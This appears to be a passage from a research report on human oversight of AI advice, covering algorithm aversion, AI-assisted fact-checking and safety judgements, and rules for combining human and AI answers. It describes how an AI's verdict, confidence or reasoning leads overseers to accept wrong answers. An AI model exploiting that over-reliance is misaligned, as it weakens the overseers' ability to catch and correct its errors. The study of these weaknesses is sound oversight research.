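Some organisations might instead require a written reason for each override, a rule the forcing experiments don't test. Suppose an overseer disagrees with an AI on 100 cases a day and each reason takes two minutes to write. Accepting the AI's advice every time would save the overseer more than three hours of writing, so we would expect the rule to increase acceptance of both correct and incorrect advice. An organisation could remove this incentive by asking for reasons in a random sample of all disagreements,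 including those where the overseer accepted the AI's advice.

### Room for small adjustments

People who dislike handing a decision to an algorithm may mind less if they can change its answer a little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, paid people for accurate forecasts and let them choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. Many more chose the algorithm when they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. This held even when they could make only very small changes, which suggests that people wanted some control but not necessarily much.

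In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) used the same task, predicting American students' ranks in a maths test, with 292 participants in Switzerland. Participants chose between an algorithm's estimates and another person's, after being told that the two were equally accurate on average. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they had to submit the estimate unchanged, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it freely (p = .01). The smaller effect is not surprising, since nobody had to give up their own forecast for the algorithm's.

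On average, participants' adjustments made the predictions less accurate. Participants were less likely to change an estimate that was far from the truth than one that was nearly right, and when they did change a bad estimate, they tended to change it by less. They were nevertheless more confident in their answers than participants who could not adjust anything (48 out of 100, compared with 41).

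A tight limit on adjustments prevents most of this harm, but it also prevents most corrections. If an algorithm's estimate is wrong by 20 points and an overseer can move it by only 2, the final answer will still be wrong by at least 18. Letting people make small adjustments can persuade them to use a good forecasting tool, but it doesn't protect against a bad one. It also has no obvious equivalent when overseers can only accept or override the advice.

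### AI help for people who check AI

Some overseers check an AI's work with help from another AI. Researchers at Google DeepMind call this amplified oversight and hope it will let people supervise systems that outperform them. The company's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a person who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation may always defer to the AI.

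Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this on fact-checking. Online workers and an AI with a search engine judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of the workers 80.6%. To measure the AI's confidence, the researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and recorded how often it gave its most common answer. On the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or less, the workers were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the workers' answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff because it worked well on these sentences, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

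They then gave different groups of workers nine forms of AI help. On the 280 difficult sentences, the main forms had these effects on accuracy, compared with no help:

| What workers saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | Rose from 71% to 79% | No clear change |
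| Verdict only | Rose | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Rose | Fell |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Rose to 86% | Fell |
| Opposing arguments from two AI outputs | No clear change | No clear change |

Workers over-relied on the AI when they saw its verdict with its reasoning or confidence. When the AI was right, seeing its verdict and reasoning helped them avoid about half the mistakes they would otherwise have made, but when it was wrong, they became less accurate. The quotations helped them avoid only about a quarter of those mistakes, but didn't measurably reduce their accuracy when the AI was wrong. One likely reason is that a quotation can be accurate and useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. Quotations may also make checking quicker. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking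 the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

Combined accuracy reached 91.3% when workers were given quotations. Practice may explain part of that gain, because in a later round experienced workers from the same pool reached a combined accuracy of 90.3% with no help. In that round, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made workers less accurate.

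A larger study of safety tasks, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), found more harm. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe or whether a model was lying. Groups of three people, deciding by vote, were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. The groups and the model made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78% of the time.

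The researchers tried two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, Gemini split the task into parts and filled in those it was confident about. The accuracy figures imply these approximate rates, after allowing for changes in both directions:

| Form of help | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers | 31% | 44% |
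| Task split into parts | 51% | 40% |

Offering people alternatives did not stop them from accepting the AI's wrong answers. On a lie-detection task, when the AI's preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. Splitting the task into parts left people little to do. On questions about different cultures, the AI had already filled in 96% of the parts.

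Shi and colleagues did not treat the comparison as a randomised experiment, so the people in each group may have differed. They also judged right and wrong by each model's separate answers to the questions, which may not match the help a given person saw.

Shi and colleagues tested rules for choosing afterwards between the human and AI answers, using 260 combinations of data set, model and confidence measure. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the human or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate. A rule based on confidence works only if the AI is noticeably less confident when it is wrong, as it was in the fact-checking experiment.

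### If the overseer is senior and confident

Cognitive forcing looks least promising for a confident senior overseer. It makes people consult their own judgement, which a confident overseer already trusts, and high rank makes it easier to ignore a tedious prompt. Letting senior forecasters make small adjustments to a good algorithm's forecasts might make them more willing to use it, particularly if they value control. Showing quotations without a verdict is unlikely to do harm, but the experienced fact-checkers gained nothing from it, so a skilled senior overseer may not either.

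Rules that follow whoever is more confident could make matters worse. Suppose an AI is 80% sure and right 80% of the time, while an overseer is 70% sure and right 70% of the time. When they disagree, the rule chooses the AI's answer. If promotion raised the overseer's confidence to 90% without improving their judgement, the rule would choose the overseer's answer instead, even though the AI's is more likely to be right. Shi and colleagues saw a mild version of this. People who had help with parts of the task became more confident, so the rule chose their answers more often, but the combined result was no better. An organisation could avoid the problem by using each overseer's past accuracy instead of their stated confidence.

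Abstention is the only one of these remedies tested directly on people who think highly of their own skill, and it raised their acceptance of good advice. It still needs to be tested with an AI that is sometimes wrong and with people who hold real authority.

Independent judgement with a tie-break depends least on the overseer's attitude, because the overseer's confidence cannot change the second person's vote. It requires senior overseers to give up the final say in disputes. If they can reopen any case they lose, the result is only advice that they can ignore.

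Seniors would probably accept the role of tie-breaker more easily, and if they are also the most skilled, they contribute most in that role. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports a British trial that used them this way. When only the AI flagged a woman for recall, two or three readers with at least five years' experience reviewed the case. They could see the AI's marks, so a confident panel could still dismiss a correct warning, but they were instructed to recall women even for subtle changes that might indicate cancer. A stricter version would have the seniors record their own judgement before seeing the marks and count it as the deciding vote.
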